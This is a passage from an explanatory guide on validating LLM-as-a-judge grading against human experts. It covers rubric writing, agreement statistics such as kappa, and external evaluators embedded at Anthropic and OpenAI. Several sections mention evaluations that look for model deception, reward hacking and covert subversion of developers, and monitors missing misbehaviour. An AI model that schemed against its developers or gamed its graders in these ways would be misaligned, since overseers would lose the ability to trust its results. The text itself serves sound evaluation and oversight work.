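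Automated judges may make the loss of variety worse. Writing about search systems in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn that language models often reinforce dominant perspectives and penalize unconventional but valid work. Developers sometimes try to restore variety by instructing the model to answer as a particular kind of person, but Dietz and colleagues cite evidence that this has limits. In their view, only independent evaluations by people from diverse backgrounds can measure how much variety has been lost.

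### Professionals as graders in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tries to judge models by a professional standard, using work products from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called them equally good.

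Two professionals agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals on 66%. The difference is only five points, but the standard is fairly low, since even experienced people often disagreed about which piece of work was better. It is also unclear from these figures whether the grader's disagreements were scattered, like those between two lawyers with different tastes, or mostly favored one kind of work, such as longer briefs. OpenAI described the grader as less reliable than the experts and did not use it to replace them. GDPval-AA, a later version from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does use a language model to compare the work.

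The choice of graders also limits what a GDPval score means. Lawyers are good judges of whether a brief meets the profession's standards, but the client has to understand it and pay for it. A high score is good evidence that other lawyers would respect the work, but weaker evidence that it served the client. The maintainers who graded patches in the SWE-bench study were also qualified but imperfect judges. They would have to maintain the code, yet they accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had once merged.

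### When one company builds everything

The shop will probably buy its agent from a vendor, which may also supply the judge and the rubric. The vendor then reports that the agent handles 90% of refunds properly and that the judge agrees closely with the vendor's own human graders. The 90% figure could be too high even if nobody cheats. The vendor's staff know what the agent was trying to do, so they may read an ambiguous exchange more kindly than a customer would. They can also rewrite the rubric after seeing the results, or stop collecting grades once the numbers look good.

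It helps to have different people set the standard and keep the grades. The shop knows what it means by a proper refund, so its specialist and its customers should give the verdicts. Somebody other than the vendor should choose the sample of runs, store the grades, and decide when to publish the comparison with the automated judge. The shop can do much of this itself. Grading 200 conversations at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, a modest amount of work before letting the agent handle thousands of customers. If the shop gives the vendor some graded runs to improve the judge, it should hold back others for the final check.

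When an agent can affect people far beyond its buyers, the buyer's check isn't enough, and outside evaluators have a stronger claim to keep the grades. But they may lack the knowledge to set the standard. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, warned that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. METR's staff, for example, could keep the shop's grades honestly without knowing which refunds the shop's customers consider fair.

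### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow outsiders to do

In autumn 2026 both companies let outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for six METR staff, who have company equipment, a workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

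Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement. EconoTimes points out that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may then say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

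In one of METR's first reports under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

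The arrangement did leave room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said publicly that it was plausible those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's September principles already included time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is sensible if a report describes a security hole, but harder to justify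 if the report shows that a judge passes too much bad work, because customers may be relying on that judge's scores in the meantime.

The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

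Transluce's assignment is narrower but more relevant to the question of who checks the judge. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit has agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well some of OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task). It will see a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff involved, decides on requests for more access, and may request redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

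Critics have focused on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

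But an evaluator with a desk, a laptop and every internal message could still leave without knowing how often the company's judge passes work that people would fail. The evaluator also needs a random sample of the runs that the judge scored, with the verdicts removed, suitable people to grade them, and permission to publish how often their verdicts differ from the judge's. Neither company has announced such an arrangement.

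Two of the planned assessments come close. Transluce could regrade some of the transcripts it receives, though it has promised only to review the scope and quality of the evaluations. Mowshowitz reports that METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) for misbehavior, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Finding such failures would prove that the company's graders miss some. But METR can't estimate how often the graders are wrong overall from a search aimed at the most suspicious runs, so it would also need a random sample.

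### Work that no single reviewer can grade

The cases so far assume that the right person can read the work and judge it. But an agent that audits a year of refunds across 100,000 orders, or spends days on a research problem, may produce more than one person can check, or work that no available reviewer fully understands. If a proof checker can settle the question, people only need to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. Otherwise, there are three main options.

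**Splitting the work.** The shop could divide the audit by month and give each month to a different person. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI applies the same idea to a much harder question, whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Mowshowitz lists the four narrower claims that Apollo will examine:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
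4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Researchers can gather evidence on each claim separately, but the claims together may not support the conclusion. Twelve people could each approve one month of the audit without noticing that a refund appears in both March and April. All four of Apollo's claims could be true of a model that behaves differently after release, in situations that nobody at OpenAI created. Even experts with good access can find it hard to put the parts together. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain. People therefore have to decide how to divide the work, judge each part, and judge whether the parts together support the conclusion.

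**Giving reviewers AI help.** A second model can point out possible errors for the reviewer to check. Whether this improves the final verdict depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked the factual accuracy of AI outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone.

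Another approach gives the reviewer two models that argue opposite sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested this on disputed factual claims about COVID-19, with participants who held either mainstream or skeptical views. Participants judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single model. This is encouraging because a single adviser can mislead a reviewer unchallenged, whereas in a debate the other model argues against it and may expose the error.

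Both experiments used claims whose truth the researchers could establish by other means, because they needed to measure accuracy. The results are therefore weaker evidence about work that nobody can grade, where both models may overlook the same flaw and the reviewer can't look up the answer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is closer to real agent evaluation, and its results are less favorable to AI help, since the engineers found more broken tasks than the AI-led review did. But the engineers worked in groups of five and eventually read the AI analysis too, so the audit can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of having five people. It does suggest that a reviewer who starts from the AI's list of problems may miss faults that the AI never raised. A person still gives the final verdict in each of these set-ups, but that verdict is less independent if the AI chose the evidence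 the person examined.

**Waiting for consequences.** The shop can wait to see whether its accountants find errors in the audit, and a laboratory can test whether an agent's proposed material works. Outcomes can expose mistakes that neither reviewers nor judges noticed, and an agent can't easily influence them with a persuasive explanation. But the developer may have replaced the agent by the time they arrive. Outcomes also have many causes. Refund complaints may fall because the agent improved or because the shop began selling better bottles. People have to decide which outcomes count, how long to wait, and how much of the result to credit to the agent.

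Waiting for serious harms to happen is not acceptable, so companies set warning signs that should appear earlier, such as Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed that threshold, and METR and Anthropic did not fully agree, though they looked at much of the same evidence.

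## Writing the rubric and collecting human grades

Once the shop has chosen its graders, it needs a rubric that the judge can apply and a set of graded runs for checking the judge. The obvious order is to write the rubric first and then grade with it. But people discover much of what they want while they are grading, so it works better to alternate:

1. Draw runs at random from the agent's recent work, and set some of them aside unread.
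2. Have people grade a first batch without a rubric and write a sentence of reasons for each verdict.
3. Turn those reasons into written criteria.
4. Grade a fresh batch with the criteria, and regrade the first one.
5. Settle the disagreements, and change the rubric where its wording caused them.
6. When the rubric has stopped changing, grade the runs set aside at the start and lock those grades away, so that nobody uses them to tune the judge.

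Throughout, people grade without seeing the judge's verdict, which could sway their own.

The draw should be random because the runs people already have at hand are often unusual, such as those that led to complaints. But a random batch can miss rare failures. If the agent refunds the wrong card in 2% of runs, a batch of 50 has more than a one in three chance of containing no such run. The shop can add known failures by hand while it writes the criteria, but it should keep them out of the locked set, which has to reflect the agent's ordinary work.

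### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched developers write criteria and grade outputs in the same sitting. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automatic checks on a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, such as a word limit, based on the developer's prompt. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria and chooses whether a program or an automated judge applies each one. GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check.

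Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen compares every version of each check with her grades. A good version fails most of the outputs she disliked and few of those she liked. EvalGen keeps the best version of each check and shows her how well it matches her grades.

Nine practitioners who had built on language models each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. Their task was to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, with a one-sentence description of each name. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and both found this very useful. Others regretted not doing so, and one said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

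Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they read, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted new criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Several people went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier ones, so a grader's criteria can change even when the grades look consistent.

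Some criteria were also less clear than they looked. All nine participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One meant that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce the name Nike at all, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the # character, which matched only the second person's grades.

The study had nine people working for 40 minutes, which is too little to show how far criteria move or when they settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more students' work. Despite the study's limits, most of these experienced developers could not list their criteria in advance for a few lines of text, so a shop is unlikely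 to manage it for a whole refund conversation. A rubric written before anyone has looked at outputs is therefore likely to need revision.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) contrasts rubrics people wrote beforehand with criteria that emerged from comparing outputs. The new criteria often asked for evidence or penalized answers that listed far too many details.

### When outputs shape the criteria

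People who form their criteria by reading the agent's work may come to accept whatever it usually does. In the EvalGen study, for example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model made this mistake, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. The first rule may have been stricter than they needed. But they would have had less reason to relax it if the model had made fewer mistakes, and a standard should not depend on the model's error rate.

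Suppose the refund agent routinely pays first and tells the customer afterwards. After reading thirty polite conversations like this, a grader may decide that asking first is a formality. The shop can guard against this by writing down a few fixed requirements before anyone reads a run, such as checking the customer's identity before paying. Graders may then add criteria freely, but anyone who wants to relax one must give a reason that would apply equally to a different agent.

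Mixing in refunds handled by staff or another agent also helps, because graders then see more than one way of doing the job. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) recommends hiding the systems' names and showing their outputs in random order, because experts may otherwise favor the system they hope to deploy.

### Letting a model draft the rubric

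A model can draft a rubric in seconds, and people often like the result. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), developers edited model-written rubrics for code patches. They deleted more than they added, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues in which experts refined a model's drafts once, and people who shared the resulting rubrics agreed with one another significantly more.

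However, the small number of additions is weak evidence that the drafts were complete. A developer can easily spot an unnecessary line in a draft, but she has to think of a missing one herself. Dietz therefore wants people to write the criteria and the model only to reword them. *Rubricon* (2026) presents an automatic rubric writer but recommends that human experts always review and improve its rubrics.

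Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with a fully automatic tool on 100 product descriptions. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria people chose, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic tool's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. In a second test, on summaries of medical calls, the two tools did equally well, though EvalGen needed three checks and the automatic tool needed five. The researchers chose the criteria and also graded the outputs, which probably favored EvalGen.

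Revising a rubric where automated judges disagree, without consulting people, may not bring the judges closer to human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach with five judges from three companies. They identified the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them. On a collection of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

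Rewriting the criteria brought the judges' interpretations of the rubric closer to each other, but not closer to the experts'. The shop can still use disagreement among judges to find unclear lines, as long as its own people then decide what those lines mean.

### Pass or fail, or a score out of five

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) tested refund agents on cases where Amazon's return policy allows more than one reasonable outcome. To check their judge, they had three experts score conversations from 1 to 5 on eleven measures, such as how well the agent followed the policy. Two experts scored each of 15 conversations, and they gave the same score only 23% of the time. Their agreement was no better than chance on most measures, and kappa averaged 0.04.

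The two scores were within one point of each other 72% of the time, which Borkakoty and colleagues take as a sign that the experts agreed on the general direction. But two people picking scores at random would be within one point 52% of the time, and more often if both favored the middle of the scale. The form of kappa used in *DRIP-R* was close to zero, even though it gives partial credit for near misses. These figures are rough, since each pair of experts shared only five conversations, and the cases were deliberately difficult. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a five-point scale captures finer distinctions than pass or fail.

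Graders who mark only pass or fail don't have to decide how a 3 differs from a 4. Chrome for Developers' guide *Build an expert judge* uses pass or fail and asks experts to write a reason for each verdict. If kappa among the experts is below 0.61, the experts review the cases they disagreed about and revise the rubric. They write the rubric before they label anything, but these revisions bring the guide's method close to the alternating procedure.

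A simpler scale can't settle an open question about policy, though. In another part of *DRIP-R*, experts read ten cases and ticked every outcome they considered plausible for each, such as a full refund or a replacement. They disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten cases. Amazon's policy asks for items in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase, and one case involved headphones that the customer had tested for about two hours. The shop has to decide whether such headphones count as unused before it can expect its graders to agree.

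A pass-or-fail grade also hides differences of degree, since a clumsy explanation and an incomprehensible one may both fail. Grading several criteria separately recovers some of this information and is easier for graders. EvalGen asked for a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down per output, and three participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind at once. A five-point scale is still useful for tracking gradual improvement if the team has example runs that show what each score means.

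### Whole runs and single steps

Averaging the scores for single steps can make a run look better than it was. In *DRIP-R*, the judge gave GPT-5 an average of 4.83 out of 5 for following the policy turn by turn, but 4.02 for the conversation as a whole and 3.78 for the final decision. The other three agents showed the same pattern. This may be partly because many turns give the agent little chance to go wrong. If nine turns in a conversation score 5 and one bad refund scores 1, the average is still 4.6.

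Step-by-step grades show the developer where to repair the agent, but they are expensive, as the labeling for *OSWorld-Pro* was. A cheaper compromise is to give the whole run one verdict and note the first step that went wrong. Steps that are hard to undo, such as paying a refund, should have their own criteria.

### One grade or a list of facts

A single verdict can be hard to interpret. If a grader fails a long report, the developer can't tell from that verdict whether the problem was a wrong figure, a missing warning or the tone. Dietz and colleagues call this black-box labeling. In her later paper, Dietz adds that giving one number to a long answer is demanding, and that even trained experts tire, miss details and grade inconsistently.

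Dietz proposes instead that people write a list of facts, which she calls nuggets, and that a model only look for them in each output. An expert reads some outputs, highlights passages or types notes, and marks each fact as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model then rewords the expert's note in a standard form and shows which outputs would match it, with quotations. If the wording matches too much or too little, the expert can change it before it becomes part of the evaluation. In Dietz's example, a note about avocados and crime becomes a question about how growing demand contributed to criminal activity in Mexico.

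Every point an agent loses can then be traced to a fact that a person chose, and anyone can check the match against the quoted passage. For the refund agent's confirmation message, the list might look like this:

- **Must have:** the amount, $54.04, and the card that will receive it.
- **Should have:** the date by which the money will arrive.
- **Avoid:** a promise that the shop will make the same exception next time.

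Dietz describes a prototype but does not report an experiment comparing it with ordinary grading. The approach also suits written answers better than actions. A grader can use a list of facts to check that the agent stated the amount, but checking that the customer agreed before the money moved requires looking at the order of events. A message can contain every listed fact and still confuse the customer. The shop could use a list of facts for the confirmation message and ordinary criteria for the rest of the run.

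### How FrontierCode captures maintainers' judgment

METR had shown that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to build the maintainers' judgment into the grading. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

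For every task, the maintainer divides the criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, so good style can't compensate for a serious fault. Any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets. In the refund rubric, paying without the customer's agreement would be a blocker and a curt tone would be a non-blocker.

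In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaves correctly today, but a later change to the function could send parts of the same warning to different places. This is a blocker under the rubric, although a test of the program's current behavior would not detect it.

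Each task's author then tries to break the rubric. She imitates a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for a bad patch that passes. Devin searches for further ways to cheat. She also writes a valid patch that differs from the reference solution, since a rubric that fails it is too rigid. Finally, she writes four patches meant to span scores from 0 to 100%, to check that the rubric separates better work from worse. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result. Researchers also attempt some tasks themselves to make sure the instructions are clear.

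Some grading automatically allows for different solutions. A model can adapt the tests to the names an agent chose, which addresses the fault OpenAI found in a test that required a function to be called "get_annotation".

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, keeps most of this method. It draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. Some of its criteria concern thoroughness, meaning requirements an agent should infer without being told. For example, if the task describes a bug that also exists in a parallel part of the code, the agent should fix both. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, had counted tests for undescribed work as faults. Such a requirement is fair if a competent developer could have inferred it from the code, and someone who knows the project has to decide that.

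In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch in the original project, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition attributes many of these differences to faults its reviewers found in the original patches. The standard is therefore closer to what maintainers would accept after careful review than to what they originally merged.

The evidence that FrontierCode grades accurately comes from Cognition. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. They do not report how often maintainers who had never seen the rubric would merge the passing patches, which would be a more direct test. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, but this also makes outside checks harder. The results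 for the previous version on Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page come from Cognition's leaderboard.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the scores. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises its coding model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Cognition thus published a new version on which its own model fell much further behind the leader, which makes deliberate favoritism less likely but gives little evidence about whether the grades match maintainers' decisions.

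### Settling disagreements and locking the grades

When two graders disagree, the shop should find out why before it chooses a verdict. If one overlooked a message, she can correct her grade. If they read a criterion differently, the shop should reword it and have them regrade the runs it affects. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the shop has to decide what the rule is and write it down.

A shortcut in resolving disagreements between graders can shift the human standard. Borkakoty and colleagues used an adjudicator, but about three quarters of the disagreements had no explicit resolution. In those cases they took the higher of the two scores, which they acknowledge made the standard more generous. Their judge still scored an average of 0.33 points above that standard, so it was probably even more lenient relative to the experts' original scores.

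A team with only one expert can still check whether her grades are consistent. Chrome for Developers suggests that she regrade a random tenth of her cases a week later without seeing her first grades. If the two sets of grades differ much, the rubric isn't ready.

Once the rubric is ready, people grade the runs that the shop set aside at the start, and someone other than the judge's developer keeps those grades locked. The developer can use all the earlier grades to rewrite the judge's instructions or to supply examples for its prompt. She can't use the locked grades, because a judge tuned on particular runs will usually match people better on those runs than on new ones. Borkakoty and colleagues used 5 of their 30 graded cases for tuning and kept 25 for the test. Chrome for Developers recommends a final test of 15 to 20 unseen cases, but test sets as small as these can reveal only large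 faults in the judge.

The locked runs also have to differ enough from the others. Han and Kim divided their data by source article or conversation, so that no source text appeared on both sides. The shop should likewise keep all conversations with one customer, or all runs of one test scenario, on the same side. Han and Kim also fixed the rubrics, judge settings and analysis before extracting the human grades for the test. If the developer studies the locked grades to see why the judge failed, then changes it, she needs a new locked set. Changing the rubric later causes a similar problem, because the old grades no longer represent the same standard.

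### A checklist for one rubric item

The shop's first draft of the rubric might say, "The agent obtained the customer's agreement." After a few dozen runs, the graders have disagreed about whether half-hearted replies count, and one has noticed a customer who said "that's fine" to a different question.

Even a clear criterion is of little use if the judge doesn't apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues) tested this on medical conversations by reversing the meaning of a criterion and leaving the conversation and the answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers did some checking by hand. The shop can try the same test on a few of its own runs.

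| Check | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Can graders find what the item describes? | "The agent obtained the customer's agreement." | "Before the agent issued the refund, the customer had requested or accepted the correct amount and card." |
| Has the shop decided the borderline replies? | No | "Ok, I guess" counts. "Whatever" does not, so the agent must ask again. |
| Do graders have the evidence? | Messages only | Messages and tool calls, in order |
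| What verdicts can they give? | 1 to 5 | Pass, fail or cannot tell, with the message that decided it |
| Does failing the item fail the run? | Not stated | Yes, it is a blocker |
| Can a bad run pass? | Yes, if the customer says "that's fine" to another question | No, she has to accept the amount and the card |
| Can a good run fail? | Yes, if the grader insists on a separate "yes" after the customer has asked for "$54.04 back on my Visa" | No, her request is enough |
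| Did the agent's habits weaken the item? | Not checked | No. A grader proposed exempting small refunds because the agent rarely asked about them, and the returns specialist refused. |
| Does reversing the item reverse the judge's verdict? | Not tested | Yes, in 19 of 20 trial runs |

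## Measuring how closely the judge follows the people

Suppose the shop drew 200 refund runs at random for the locked set. People passed 140 of them and failed 60. Using the same rubric, the judge passed 133 of the 140 runs that people passed and 24 of the 60 that people failed.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 133 | 24 | 157 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 36 | 43 |
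| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which the judge and the people gave the same verdict:

raw agreement = (133 + 36) / 200 = 84.5%

The true pass rate is the share of the runs people passed that the judge also passed. The false pass rate is the share of the runs people failed that the judge nevertheless passed:

true pass rate = 133 / 140 = 95%

false pass rate = 24 / 60 = 40%

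This judge agrees with people on 84.5% of runs, yet it passes two of every five bad runs. Raw agreement largely obscures this because good runs, which the judge marks correctly 95% of the time, outnumber bad runs, which it marks correctly 60% of the time (0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%). If the agent improved until people passed 90% of its runs, agreement would rise to 91.5% without any change in the judge. At that point, a program that passed every run without reading it would agree with people 90% of the time.

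To calculate kappa, the shop first needs the agreement that luck alone would produce. The judge passed 78.5% of the runs. If it had handed out those passes at random, it would still have agreed with people quite often:

chance agreement = 0.70 × 0.785 + 0.30 × 0.215 = 0.614

kappa = (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614) ≈ 0.60

The judge's agreement with people is about 60% of the way from chance to perfect. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' tool calls, follows the convention of calling 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" agreement and anything higher "substantial".

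A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of zero, which makes kappa more informative than raw agreement. But kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. Another judge might fail 25 good runs and pass only 6 bad ones. It would also make 31 mistakes, so its raw agreement would still be 84.5%, and its kappa would be 0.66. But it would put the agent's success rate at 60.5%, compared with 78.5% for the judge in the table and 70% for people. A shop that wants to stop bad refunds would much prefer the stricter judge, even though it sends more good runs to staff for review.

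The 40% is also uncertain because it comes from only 60 runs. The judge's long-run false pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 53%, and its true pass rate from 90% to 98%. To halve the uncertainty in the false pass rate, the shop would need about 240 runs that people failed, or about 800 random runs in all.

### Agreement among people

A kappa of 0.60 may mean the judge is poor or the rubric allows several readings. To find out which, the shop can have two people grade the same runs separately and calculate kappa between them. If they reach 0.85, competent readers can apply the rubric consistently, and the judge needs work. If they also reach only 0.60, a better model is unlikely to help much until the shop clarifies the rubric or decides whose reading counts.

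In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior by AI models, three pairs of people judged whether responses broke a particular rule. Each pair had its own set of 30 responses, and both people in a pair judged the same 30. The people in a pair agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the automated judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). With so few responses, that difference is too small to show that the automated judge was worse.

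The two comparisons have to use the same kind of target, though. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that judges often appear to match or surpass people because researchers compare the judge with a pooled human label, such as a majority vote. Suppose three people and a judge are each right on 85% of runs and make unrelated mistakes. Any two of the people agree on 74.5% of runs. But the majority vote is right on about 94% of runs, so the judge agrees with it on about 81%. The judge therefore looks better than a person, although it is only as accurate. A fair comparison would also measure how often a fourth person agrees with the majority of the three.

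### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a formal test. It asks whether a judge could stand in for one of several human graders:

1. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person matches more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
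3. A statistical test determines whether the judge falls short of that person by less than a chosen margin. The margin reflects the judge's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, the shop checks whether its returns specialist or the judge better matches the other graders on 100 runs. The two match equally well on 80 runs, the specialist matches better on 12, and the judge matches better on 8. So she does at least as well as the judge on 92% of runs, and the judge does at least as well as she does on 88%. This four-point gap is well within the 20-point margin for experts, so the judge wins. With a 10-point margin, the judge would not win, because 100 runs would be too few to rule out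 chance.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten collections of human labels. With basic prompts, there were two collections on which no model passed and four on which almost all did. The results also varied within a single task. When assessing images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Results depended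 mainly on the task, so a developer can't assume that a judge that passed on another task will pass on hers.

Passing the alternative annotator test doesn't guarantee that a judge catches bad work. If three people agree perfectly on 100 runs and fail 8 of them, a judge that passes every run trails each person by only 8 points, so it passes the test at the expert margin. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for lopsided data like this. Omar and colleagues' test would reject this judge because the loss it allows falls to zero when people agree perfectly. Both tests also favor a judge that follows the majority, so a judge could pass while ignoring the blind grader's objection to picture-only labels. Omar and colleagues suggest testing separately within each group of graders when the groups' views matter.

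### Right order, wrong verdicts

Developers often use judges to compare agents, and a judge can rank agents correctly while getting many individual runs wrong. Suppose people pass 50%, 60% and 70% of three agents' runs. The judge in the table, with its true pass rate of 95% and false pass rate of 40%, would pass 67.5%, 73% and 78.5%. The ranking is correct, but the judge still passes 40% of the bad runs, and the 10-point gaps between agents shrink to 5.5 points.

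A judge can match people's overall pass rate and still get individual runs wrong. If people pass 50 of an agent's 100 runs and the judge passes exactly the other 50, the pass rates match but every verdict is wrong. Real judges don't fail this badly, but Dietz and colleagues cite an evaluation of conversational systems in which measures that ranked the systems perfectly correlated with people's individual labels at between 0.12 and 0.61. They recommend always reporting agreement on individual labels as well.

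*Judge's Verdict* reports a similar gap. Of the 54 judges tested, 36 had scores that correlated strongly with people's, but only 27 of those reached human-level agreement on individual labels. For instance, a judge that scores everything one point too high correlates perfectly with people but never gives the same score as they do.

Rankings also contain little information when there are few systems to rank. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with people's votes in 4,000 contests among nine systems. Each judge's ranking was consistent with random mistakes, but the ranking alone couldn't rule out a systematic preference for some systems. This matters because a systematic preference can put the wrong agent first, while random mistakes mostly make the differences between agents harder to see.

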